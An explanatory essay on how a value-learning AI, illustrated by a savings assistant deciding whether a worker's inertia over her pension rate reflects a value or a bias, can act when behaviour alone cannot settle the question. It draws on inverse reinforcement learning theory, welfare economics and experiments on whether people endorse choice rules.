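# How a value learner should act when nothing settles whether a drive is a value or a bias

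## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour and statements, and acts on the result. It has to infer this because nobody can write out in advance everything that matters to a person, and a machine given a hand-written goal will pursue it even where it is incomplete or wrong. In the classic form, inverse reinforcement learning, the system uses what a person does to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. Chatbot developers use a looser method. They train models on people's choices between candidate answers, which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes as substituting preferences for values. Those choices only partly determine the learned reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*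 (2026).

A value learner learns from human choices, which contain mistakes. A system that only imitates people can copy those mistakes. The researcher Rohin Shah, introducing a post by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that a system meant to do better than the people it serves has to identify which parts of their behaviour to improve on. The usual shortcut is to assume that people mostly pick the better option and make mistakes at random. Random mistakes average out with enough data, but under this assumption, a mistake that someone makes every time looks like something they want.

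Suppose a savings assistant manages a worker's retirement account. Her employer enrolled her at a default contribution rate, and she has never changed it, although the assistant's forecasts support a higher one. Her habit of staying put is a drive, meaning a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, and it could be a value or a bias. If it is a value, she stays at the default partly because she wants her money matters settled and out of sight. If it is a bias, she wants a decent income at seventy, and inertia is getting in the way. The assistant has a complete record of her account, but can it tell from that record which reading is right?

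### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases, even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The policy, π, is this complete description of behaviour. To explain π, the learner needs a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) fits when p(R) = π, meaning that someone who wanted what R describes and pursued it as p describes would act exactly as this person does.

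Every reward function R fits the policy π, because some planner turns R into π. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs π does this for any R. Three extreme pairs of planner and reward function show how this works for the worker's choice between staying at the default and switching.

| Agent | Reward for staying | Reward for switching | How the planner works | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
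| Rational | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward | stays |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward | stays |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | outputs "stay" whatever the reward | stays |

An assistant that adopts the rational pair leaves her where she is. If it adopts the anti-rational pair, it concludes that she hates the default and moves her out at once. The indifferent pair gives it no reason to do anything. The assistant also cannot find a course of action that is tolerable under every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to point out that, whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

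Some ambiguity in inferred rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change what a person prefers. Other ambiguity disappears once the learner has watched someone behave optimally in enough different environments. Economists who estimate tastes from choices face ambiguity that is harder to remove, even for people who make no systematic errors. Their models explain a choice by how heavily the person discounts the future, what she finds rewarding and what she believes will happen. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why behaviour doesn't single out one combination of these without further restrictions. The worker might be impatient, dislike paperwork or expect the market to fall. If the person may also plan irrationally, the learner can no longer count on resolving the ambiguity by watching her in more environments.

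### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

When too many theories fit the data, scientists normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this with a very general measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour and takes hardly any extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs in the table are almost as simple as this limit allows, because each consists of the behaviour plus a little code. The rational pair, for example, amounts to "reward whatever she does, then maximise reward".

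A reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgement about when people are being irrational, should take much longer to describe than the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. It has to specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. For example, anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on the price people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable pair has to include a great many facts like this. Where people disagree about what is rational, it also has to match some judgements and not others. Cultures differ in how they explain the same act, and individuals change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The behaviour doesn't supply any of this information, so a learner that prefers short explanations will prefer an absurd pair to a reasonable one.

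This last part of the argument is the least certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. A reasonable pair can be complicated without being more complicated than the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour. If people do pursue goals through faulty planning, that program might contain the reasonable pair, and a search for short programs would then find the pair first. Nobody has ruled this out. Shah adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and considers it suggestive for the complexity penalties that machine learning engineers use in practice.

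A second result needs no conjecture. If we negate both the reward and the planner, so that a planner that tried to maximise reward now tries to minimise it, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The negations add almost nothing to the length of the program, so program length gives little reason to trust an account of what someone wants over its exact opposite.

No engineer would use the anti-rational pair, and a little extra information rules it out. Choosing between the value reading and the bias reading of the worker's inertia is harder, because both sound reasonable and fit everything she has done, yet they lead to different recommendations. To choose, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are premises about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. Observation alone cannot supply these premises.

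Later work has mostly looked for better assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats that behaviour underdetermines reward unless one assumes the right map between them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model a person who is still learning to act well, and prove guarantees for some methods and impossibility results for others. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that the learner knows what people want in a few tasks. The learner measures their errors there and applies the resulting error model to tasks where their aims are unknown. For the worker, such a task might be a refund that she could claim with one form. If she leaves it unclaimed, it looks like inertia is keeping her from something she is known to want. But someone could still say that she values not filling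 in forms, in which case the "known" reward was also an assumption.

### Looking inside the agent

Besides behaviour, a value learner could use evidence of how an agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing to him, and have decided from his confident manner that his hand is better than hers. She makes the same call either way, but anyone who could read her code would see whether she computes the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, or studies Bob and calls when she thinks his hand is better.

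Armstrong's toy model in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* applies this to anchoring. An agent sees an object and a random whole number, then names the price it would pay. The random number gets a quarter of the weight in that price. If the agent's own valuation gets the rest, it will offer 35 for an object it values at 20 when the number is 80, and 15 when the number is 0. For Armstrong, whether this is an error depends on which part of the agent's valuation the number affects. Suppose the valuation averages a measure of how much the agent needs the object, a comparison with similar objects, and its emotional response to the object. If the random number affects the need or the comparison, it can only be noise, since it has no bearing on either. If it affects the emotional part, one could just about argue that the agent enjoys naming prices close to numbers it has recently heard.

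In a follow-up at the end of February 2018, Armstrong gave the agent a model of itself that wrongly predicts that its prices depend only on the object. He suggested that, because this self-model leaves out the random number, one could justifiably take the model as the agent's values and the number's influence as a bias. The case is stronger in a further version, where the agent sometimes knows about the number's influence and, whenever it does, blocks its future self from seeing the number. It is hard to say that an agent values a drive it takes precautions against.

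A reader agreed that an agent should make a decent effort to tell the AI which of the agent's drives are biases, then raised a messier example. A philosopher uses heroin. Sometimes he thinks the drug satisfies his full preferences and sometimes he thinks it doesn't, even though the experience of taking it stays the same. Introspection changes his view, and a philosophical argument or a look at his own brain scans might change it too. He can never be sure that he has finished changing his mind. One could tell the AI to use whatever verdict he would reach after very long thought, but his thinking might never converge. The reader also suggested that it may be fundamentally indeterminate whether some drives are values or biases. Armstrong replied that he thinks it is indeterminate in principle, but that people can still make some good judgements in practice.

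### Unknown and indeterminate

In the heroin case, the philosopher's drive may be definitely a value or definitely a bias, even though he hasn't worked out which. Or there may be nothing about him, including his future conclusions, that makes either answer correct, in which case the drive's status is indeterminate. The theorem about planners and rewards is compatible with both possibilities. It shows that behaviour doesn't determine the reward, but a person could still have a definite reward in their head. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves write of a "true decomposition" that simplicity doesn't identify.

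A better argument for indeterminacy comes from welfare economics. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but nothing in the experiment shows whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

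Imagining a flawless reasoner may not settle whether a drive is a value or a bias. Infante and colleagues take Joe, who picks cake or fruit according to which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and imagine him with complete information and unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control. This improved Joe knows everything the fruit would do for his health and exactly how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula for weighing one against the other. If there is none, he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking whatever is in front, just as the ordinary Joe would. So even without errors, he may have no underlying preference. The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often it does or that the savings worker is such a case.

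Energy tariffs are a contrasting case. When suppliers sell an identical product, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and Infante and colleagues are willing to call this a mistake because the options can be ranked by price, whatever anyone thinks of them.

What a value learner should do depends on whether the answer is unknown or indeterminate. If it is unknown, the learner can assign a probability to each reading, gather more evidence when a mistake would do serious harm, and eventually turn out right or wrong. If it is indeterminate, there is no fact for those probabilities to describe, and more evidence about the person may improve predictions of what she will do without helping to settle whether the drive is a value or a bias. Asking her might even create the preference that the question was meant to discover. A learner that wrongly assumes a hidden fact may keep asking forever,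 or act with more confidence than its evidence supports. One that decides too early that there is no fact will leave a customer on an expensive tariff out of respect for a preference she doesn't have.

A designer can't count on current models to notice whether a problem has a determined answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) distinguish problems with incomplete information about preferences from problems with no valid solution, and find that leading language models systematically fail to tell determined cases from undetermined ones. Their problems involve combining several people's preferences, so the result applies to a single person's drives only by analogy.

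### The case for a fact

There is good reason to think that there is usually a fact about whether a drive is a value or a bias. People agree strikingly often about what counts as a bias. Almost nobody thinks that anchored shoppers really value paying prices close to a number they have just heard, and *Normative assumptions regret* observes that such judgements often seem to have predictive power. Both the agreement and the successful predictions would be odd if everyone were projecting arbitrary readings onto neutral behaviour. This suggests that people are detecting something real about one another, by means that a learner restricted to behaviour doesn't have.

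This agreement has limits, which *Three anchorings* illustrates with chocolate. People pay more for a bar after hearing a high random number, and nearly everyone calls that a bias. They also pay more for delicious chocolate than for disgusting chocolate, which is plainly a preference. They would presumably pay less to a rude seller than to a polite one, but people disagree about whether that is a bias, because rudeness doesn't alter the chocolate, yet it seems reasonable to care how one is treated. The worker's attachment to her default looks more like the response to the rude seller than the response to the random number. Some people will say it is obviously inertia, and others will say that being left in peace is worth paying for.

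People may also agree in their judgements because they share normative assumptions. Seeing an agent's inner workings doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. In *Anchoring vs Taste*, an agent pays £1 or £3 for a chocolate bar, depending in one scenario on a number it has seen on a wheel and in another on whether the bar contains nuts. One part of the agent passes on information about the nuts to be assessed as a relevant consideration, but never passes on the number. This makes the number a bias and the nuts a taste only if we assume that whatever the agent doesn't pass on is irrelevant to its reward. That assumption is plausible, but examining the agent's inner workings wouldn't confirm it.

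So for many drives a learner should expect to find an answer, or at least a judgement that hardly anyone would dispute. But the savings assistant can't rely on finding one. It has to do something with the account this month, and it would be better off with a way of acting it could defend even if no answer came.

### Five ways to act without a verdict

The assistant may not need such a policy for part of the job. It can make any changes to the account that are improvements on every admissible reading, and it can show the worker what her inertia costs her and ask whether she endorses it. For the rest, it has five policies available. It can defer, leaving the decision to her and carrying it out. It can preserve her options by avoiding steps that would be hard to undo if she later decided the other way. It can set a conservative default, an arrangement that applies when she does nothing and does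 tolerably well on either reading. It can flag the tension, by changing how the choice appears to her or by helping her think it through for herself. Or it can hedge, giving each reading some weight and moving her contribution part of the way.

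## Finding the choices on which the readings agree

Before looking for choices on which the readings agree, the savings assistant can correct ordinary mistakes. Some of these mistakes look like conflicts between the value reading and the bias reading.

### Removing plain mistakes

If the worker wrongly believes that changing her contribution rate costs a fee, her staying put reveals little about whether she likes being left alone. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, and get hit by traffic from the right. They propose that an analyst should discard the choices a person makes when she misunderstands her options and rely on those she makes when she understands them. A short test of what she knows can be enough to prove the misunderstanding. On their definition, the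 mistake is in how she understands the options, not in what she chooses given that understanding, so correcting it requires no judgement about her tastes.

A learner can also infer mistakes and preferences together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe an agent θ by its utility function, its beliefs, how randomly it acts, how strongly it discounts the future, and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. Given a sequence of actions a, their program uses Bayes' rule, P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ), to find the most plausible combinations of these features. The model multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of discounting. People who discount this way may plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one when it comes within reach.

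In one example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. Their program infers that she either acts very randomly or prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, which suggests she foresaw it. But if a nearby noodle shop is closed, she might have been heading there without knowing. In another example, an agent eats donuts twice and visits the café once, and the program still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A program that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, people gave the highest ratings to Alice giving in to temptation and Beth avoiding it.

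This method is most useful for false beliefs. Whether Beth knows that the noodle shop is closed is a fact that further evidence could reveal. For temptation, however, the program treats the agent's undiscounted utility as her preference and the pull of the nearby donut as a departure from it. The program can't test this normative assumption, and the human judges' agreement shows only that many people share it. Even under this assumption, Evans and colleagues find that a few actions often fit several explanations.

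### Deciding which readings are admissible

Once the assistant has corrected what it can, it needs a list of admissible readings. The list can't include every reward function that fits her behaviour, because some of those functions are exact opposites, so whatever is better on one is worse on the other.

Welfare economists shorten the list by taking readings from what the person herself chooses under different frames. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as the order of options on a page, that changes what people choose but, the analyst assumes, not what is good for them. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, assume that a person chooses consistently as long as the frame stays fixed, and that her choices in one of the frames show what is best for her. Each frame then supplies one candidate reading. For the worker,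 one reading comes from how she behaves when a default is in place, and another from what she picks when she has to choose actively. A reading on which she wants to be poor is excluded, because she doesn't choose poverty under any frame.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that another person chooses for her. If the choice is between a red car and a green one, the colours stay the same whoever chooses, so colour belongs to the options. When she chooses is a condition of her choosing, so they would treat it as a frame.

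Defaults are harder to classify. The worker likes to leave things as they are, so on the value reading the best contribution rate for her depends partly on which rate is the default. A frame by definition can't affect what is best for her, so anyone who calls the default a frame has already rejected the value reading. Naik and Reck avoid this in their main treatment of defaults by making the default part of the option. The worker then chooses between "5%, where 5% is the default" and "8%, where 5% is the default", and the open question is whether her reluctance to leave the default counts toward what is best for her.

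The designer of a value learner therefore makes a normative decision before the learner compares anything. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about which choices to exclude, but argue that their method shows where such disagreements come from. They also show that removing choices from the evidence can make the rule rank more options but never fewer. This gives a designer who wants answers a reason to exclude too much. Including an eccentric reading leaves the assistant with fewer answers, but excluding a reading that the worker would recognise as her own could lead it to harm her with confidence. It seems safer to keep any reading that informed people seriously defend, and to require a stated reason for each exclusion.

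Bernheim and Rangel point out that if the worker says which of her choices should count, her answer is itself another choice, made at a particular time and under a particular frame. If it conflicts with the others, we need a reason to prefer it, and appealing to a further choice about that choice leads to a regress. Her answer therefore isn't automatically decisive, though experiments in which people revise their own choices may show that it deserves some weight.

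### Applying the unanimity rule

In Bernheim and Rangel's original version, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Naik and Reck state the rule in terms of frames. If the person ranks x at least as high as y in every frame θ (x ≽ y), then x is at least as good for her as y. If she also ranks x strictly higher in some frame that carries any weight, then x is better. Under this unanimity rule, one option counts as better than another only if every admissible reading ranks it at least as high and some reading ranks it higher. Economists apply the same test, called Pareto dominance, to groups of people, with the group's members in place of one person's readings.

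Suppose the worker's money is in a fund that charges higher fees than an otherwise identical one, and the assistant can switch funds without bothering her. The assistant scores three options under each reading.

| Option | Value reading | Bias reading |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep her rate, switch to the cheaper fund | 5 | 4 |
| B: keep her rate and the present fund | 3 | 2 |
| C: raise her rate, switch to the cheaper fund | 4 | 6 |

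A beats B on both readings, so the assistant can discard B without deciding whether her inertia is a value or a bias. The readings rank A and C differently, because A is better if she values leaving her rate alone and C is better if inertia is keeping her from a larger pension. The rule uses only the order of the scores within each column, so the 6 in the last column doesn't make C the winner, and multiplying every score on the bias reading by ten wouldn't change the result.

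C also beats B on both readings, but only because C includes the cheaper fund, which on the value reading outweighs the disturbance of a higher rate. Whether the higher rate is itself better still depends on the reading. An assistant that looked for any improvement on the present arrangement could move her straight to C and report that C is better on both readings. To avoid settling a disputed question by bundling it with an undisputed one, the assistant should use the rule to discard options, comparing each option with all the others available.

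Bernheim and Rangel prove two results that make their rule suitable here. The strict version never ranks options in a circle, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats. Any other rule that never overrules the person's own choices ranks fewer pairs of options than theirs.

### Why agreement counts when no reading is correct

If one of the readings is true and the assistant merely doesn't know which, the unanimity rule is easy to justify. When every reading on the list ranks A above B, A is better than B as long as the true reading is on the list. Naik and Reck justify the rule this way, since they assume that a true preference exists. An indeterminate drive may have no true reading, so the rule needs another justification in that case.

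Supervaluationism, a theory of vague language, supplies one. No fact fixes the exact height at which a man becomes tall, but there is a range of acceptable cut-offs, perhaps from 180 to 188 centimetres. According to supervaluationists, a vague claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false. A man of 200 centimetres is therefore tall, because he is above every acceptable cut-off. If we treat the admissible readings as acceptable ways of making "what the worker wants" precise, it is true that A is better for her than B, but neither true nor false that A is better for her than C.

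The theory also affects how a learner should combine claims. On the value reading, A is the best of the three options, and on the bias reading, C is. So "A is best" and "C is best" are each neither true nor false, but "the best option is A or C" is true because it holds on both readings. Kleene's three-valued logic, which Hosseini and colleagues mention as a framework for open preference questions, would make that last statement indeterminate, because it works out the value of an "or" statement from the values of its parts, and both parts are indeterminate. A learner that stored a separate "don't know" for each option would lose the information that B is not the best.

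Language models can make cruder errors with such comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, pairs of bundles in which neither bundle beat the other item by item. The models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when the other contained twenty items. In separate tests on pairs of items, offering "not enough information" as an answer helped one model but led another to choose it even when the question had an answer. These models are older than today's strongest, and a designer can avoid the problem by having ordinary code compare the scores.

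A critic could object that agreement among readings has no authority if none of them is correct. A supervaluationist would reply that no cut-off for "tall" is correct either, yet a man of 200 centimetres is plainly tall. Bernheim and Rangel reply instead that choices may deserve respect simply because they are the person's choices, not because they reveal something behind them. Both replies still require deciding what is admissible. It is unclear whether 179 centimetres is an acceptable cut-off, and some readings of a drive will be borderline in the same way.

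### When the rule gives no answer

The most common complaint about the unanimity rule is that it settles too little. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, show that this is a serious problem for anyone who has to choose a frame. Suppose the worker can choose either 5% or 8% and keeps whichever is the default. For 8% to count as at least as good as 5%, she must never choose 5% alone when 8% is available, but she does so when 5% is the default. The same argument applies in reverse to 5%. If all her choices count as evidence, the rule can't rank these two defaults, or any other two frames that lead her to choose differently, and those are the cases in which the choice of frame matters.

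Bernheim and Rangel reply that the rule leaves a wide range of options undecided only when the person's choices are very inconsistent. They consider someone who divides her income between two goods and whose liking for the second depends on an irrelevant number she has just heard. The rule can't choose among the purchases that lie between her two extreme choices, but it excludes every other way of spending the same budget. As the number's influence shrinks, the range shrinks towards a single choice. Similarly, suppose that framing moves the worker's preferred rate only between 5% and 8%, and that on each reading rates get steadily worse the further they are from the best one. The assistant can then exclude 2% and 15%. But if she would keep any default rate she was given, the rule excludes almost nothing.

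The unanimity rule gives no answer when the readings disagree about which rate is better for her. This is a failure if there is a fact about which rate is better, but it is correct if there is no such fact, since any ranking would then be made up. Naik and Reck rank the options in such cases by giving the readings weights or by choosing the option with the best worst case. Both methods require judgements that the unanimity rule avoids.

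### When the person never noticed an option

A more worrying objection is that the rule can give the wrong answer. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (*Revealed Attention*, 2012) imagine a supermarket customer who looks only at the first of two aisles. The shop always puts product y in the first aisle when it has any, and product x is too bulky to share an aisle with y. Whenever both are in stock, x is in the second aisle, where she never sees it. She likes x better, but she never buys it when y is available, and she sometimes buys y. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore ranks y as better for her.

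Masatlioglu and colleagues recover her real preference from how her purchases change when products sell out. If removing a product she wasn't buying changes what she buys, she must have noticed that product. With four products in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and she buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she buys x, so she must have noticed y earlier and preferred z to it. When z sells out too, the fourth product moves into the first aisle and she buys that, so she must have noticed z and preferred x to it. She therefore prefers x to z and z to y.

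Masatlioglu and colleagues also require unanimity. They conclude that someone prefers x to y only if every combination of preferences and attention that fits her choices ranks x higher. Their objection is therefore a reason to consider more explanations of her choices, including that she never saw one of the options, but we can still require those explanations to agree.

In the supermarket case, Bernheim and Rangel would drop, at the first step, the choices the customer made while misunderstanding what was on offer. That prevents the error, but it removes every choice she made when both x and y were in stock, so an assistant would have to show her the two together. Naik and Reck assume there is no inattention. They suggest that a fuller theory might explain inattention by the effort that attention takes, but someone would then have to decide whether that effort counts, which raises the value-or-bias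 question again.

The savings worker's choices may reflect inattention. Imas, Jin and Lü (2026), in *Limited Consideration Sets and Financial Decision-Making*, point out that the usual way of judging small investors compares their choices with everything on the market, which assumes that they have weighed thousands of assets. The assistant can't rule out inattention by checking that the worker's choices are consistent, because someone who always stays at her default may have considered and rejected every other rate, or may never have noticed that there were others. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, show that many other models of choice can be rewritten as special cases of limited attention, so the same behaviour often fits both kinds of explanation. A log showing whether she ever opened the page that lists the other rates would be more informative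 than another year of contributions.

### Which gaps more evidence could close

Benkert and Netzer compare two shoppers who look alike but differ in what an observer can learn about them. Both rank four products c, a, b, d from best to worst. One shopper uses a search engine and looks at the second page of results only if nothing on the first is available. With a and b on the first page, her choices show that she prefers a to b and c to d, which leaves six of the 24 possible rankings. With a and d on the first page, they show that she also prefers a to d and c to b, which leaves four rankings, all with a and c as the top two. The observer therefore knows to put a and c on the first page without knowing her full ranking.

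The other shopper takes the first product that is good enough. Both a and c are good enough, so she takes whichever of them comes first. Rearranging the list will not reveal that she prefers c.

As these cases suggest, the assistant can test each pair of remaining readings by looking for a situation in which they predict different choices. If it finds one, it can wait for that situation or create it. If two readings predict the same choices in every situation, more records of her choices won't distinguish them. For example, if someone always accepts whichever of two pension plans is the default, changing the default reveals only that she accepts defaults. Even when choices could settle the matter, doing so may take many observations. In the worst case Benkert and Netzer identify, finding the best frame for four options requires observing choices under 23 different frames.

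The test depends on knowing how the person makes decisions. Benkert and Netzer describe two theories in which one frame reveals a person's true preference and another reverses it, but the theories differ on which frame reveals it. If someone picks the first option under one frame and the second under the other, her choices fit both theories, which imply opposite preferences. More choices under these frames can't show which theory is right, but other evidence, such as eye-tracking or browsing records, might.

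A drive can fail the test even when there is a fact about whether it is a value or a bias. The shopper who settles for good enough, for example, prefers c, though her choices never show it. So before concluding that there is no such fact, the assistant should check whether the readings differ on anything that happened, such as what the worker saw, what she believed or how she reached her decision. If they do, some evidence could in principle favour one of them. If they differ only on whether her comfort in leaving the account alone should be weighed against a larger pension, more records of what she did won't settle the question, and the assistant would have to find out what she thinks of the trade-off.

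## Asking the person which drives they endorse

To learn what the worker thinks of the drive that keeps her at her default, the savings assistant has to show her the drive and its effects. Suppose she has kept the 5% rate her employer set six years ago, and that on current forecasts 8% would give her a larger pension but less to spend each month until she retires. The assistant tells her this and asks whether she wants to keep leaving the rate alone. It then classifies the drive as a value if she endorses it and as a bias if she rejects it.

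This procedure sorts drives by reflective endorsement, meaning whether a person approves of or rejects a drive after seeing what it makes them do. It is attractive because the worker herself supplies the normative assumption that the assistant couldn't infer from her behaviour. But it is of little use unless her verdict has some authority over the drive and would be much the same if the assistant had asked a little differently.

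### Why her verdict might count

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Of two people with the same addiction, one might be glad of the craving and want it back if it faded, while the other hates it and keeps failing to resist it. They may take the drug equally often, but for Frankfurt, the reluctant addict has sided with his wish to stop, which makes the craving a force acting on him and not fully his own. By the same reasoning, the worker's inertia is hers if she is content to let it guide her, and an obstacle if she has sided against it.

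A desire about a desire can have bad origins too. Someone brought up to feel ashamed of idleness may disown a love of rest that only does them good. Asking what they think of the shame leads to the regress that Bernheim and Rangel found in choices about choices, because that opinion could also have bad origins.

Armstrong calls such attitudes meta-preferences, and has proposed a way of combining a person's conflicting preferences into one set. A meta-preference raises or lowers the weight of the preferences it concerns, depending on how strongly the person holds it. A vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour therefore need not override a strong love for a particular person. If the worker faintly wishes she were someone who optimised her pension, but strongly likes being left in peace, her inertia loses only some of its weight. Armstrong says the procedure constructs the combined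 set of preferences rather than discovering it.

Many theories that appeal to endorsement use the verdict a person would give if calm, informed and thinking clearly, rather than the one they actually give. The philosopher David Enoch asked why these idealised attitudes should have more authority than actual ones. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to use a reliable clock, because there is a correct time for it to show. Similarly, if there is already a fact about whether the worker's inertia is a value, being calm and informed helps her judge it correctly. But if her attitudes are what make it a value, there is no prior fact for her to get right, and we need some other reason to prefer the answer she gives when rested to the one she gives when tired.

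Most people would probably want an assistant to act on what they say when they understand the question and aren't exhausted. That preference is one possible reason to rely on such answers. This reason doesn't depend on a hidden fact about the drive, but it justifies only the improvements to a person's judgment that she would accept, so it gives no authority to the conclusions of a flawless version of her whom she wouldn't recognise.

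Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, base an experiment on the premise that people's reconsidered choices are closer to the ones they would make with full deliberation and no errors. They concede that this is an assumption. Better but still imperfect conditions might not bring a person's answers any closer to the ideal ones.

### When people find they have broken their own rules

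The experiments closest to this procedure mostly concern lotteries. Economists have well-known rules, called axioms, for choosing consistently between lotteries, and they know which lotteries lead people to break them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied whether people regard these violations as errors. They call a violation a mistake if the person wouldn't maintain it after understanding what the rule and the choices imply.

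Nielsen and Rehbeck's 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw rules drawn with coloured circles. For transitivity, the picture showed that if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them. Participants could select the rule to make such a choice or make it themselves, and their pay could depend on the decision. They then chose between lotteries that had led people to break such rules in earlier studies. At the end, participants saw each case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict unresolved.

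Participants might have accepted any rule an experimenter offered them. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. People selected the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. But people who selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for those who didn't select it, a difference that could easily be chance.

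Of 468 conflicts between a rule and a choice, people resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by dropping the rule and keeping their choices. They left 37% as they were, and the remaining 3% were mixed cases. These percentages differed greatly between rules.

| Rule | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
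| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency: if you pick A over B once, always do so | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance: pick the lottery that gives better odds of beating any given prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change your pick | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both lotteries share shouldn't change your pick | 55% | 0% | 41% |

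Dominance was the most popular rule at the start, but participants left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether participants rejected what the rule implied in those cases or didn't understand the explanation.

The 47% is encouraging for a value learner, but it covers only people who had already said they wanted the rule. It also concerns only consistency between choices, and a drive can be consistent whether it is a value or a bias. The worker who always stays at her default breaks none of the rules in the table, so no conflict of this kind would reveal her inertia. The assistant would have to compare her habit with something else she has said, such as that she wants a decent income at seventy.

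### A redesigned experiment with the opposite result

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's original design made the rules look too appealing. A sensible rule looks better beside an absurd one, so they left out the opposite of each rule. They also called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". They let participants revisit all the choices connected with a rule together, including those that complied with it, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented each violation separately.

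They also displayed the lotteries in a way that could reveal a reason for breaking a rule. In one pair, a random number from 1 to 100 decides what both lotteries pay. Each gives a 20% chance of €30 and otherwise pays €9 or nothing. The better lottery has a 38% chance of paying nothing and the worse one has a 42% chance, so dominance favours the better one. But for a fifth of the numbers, the better lottery pays nothing while the worse one pays €30. Someone who dreads regretting such an outcome might knowingly choose the worse lottery.

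The main experiment had 237 participants in Bonn and covered four rules, for 948 combinations of person and rule. In 59% of these, the person never broke the rule. In another 16%, the final answers were too mixed to interpret. Herweg and colleagues classified the remaining quarter as mistakes if the person later endorsed the rule and corrected the choices, and as intentional violations if the person didn't endorse the rule at the end and kept breaking it. About 70% of these were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

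The studies disagree partly because the researchers counted different groups of people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had selected the rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. The table gives the share of clear cases in which people ended up without the rule and kept the choices that broke it. The column for Nielsen and Rehbeck is calculated from their figures for dropped rules and changed choices.

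| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who first selected the rule | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

Even with this restriction, people in Bonn were far more willing than people in Ohio to give up three of the four rules, and less willing to give up the fourth, dominance. Some of these results rest on few cases, and the consistency rule was stricter in Bonn because it covered lotteries with the same odds but a different layout.

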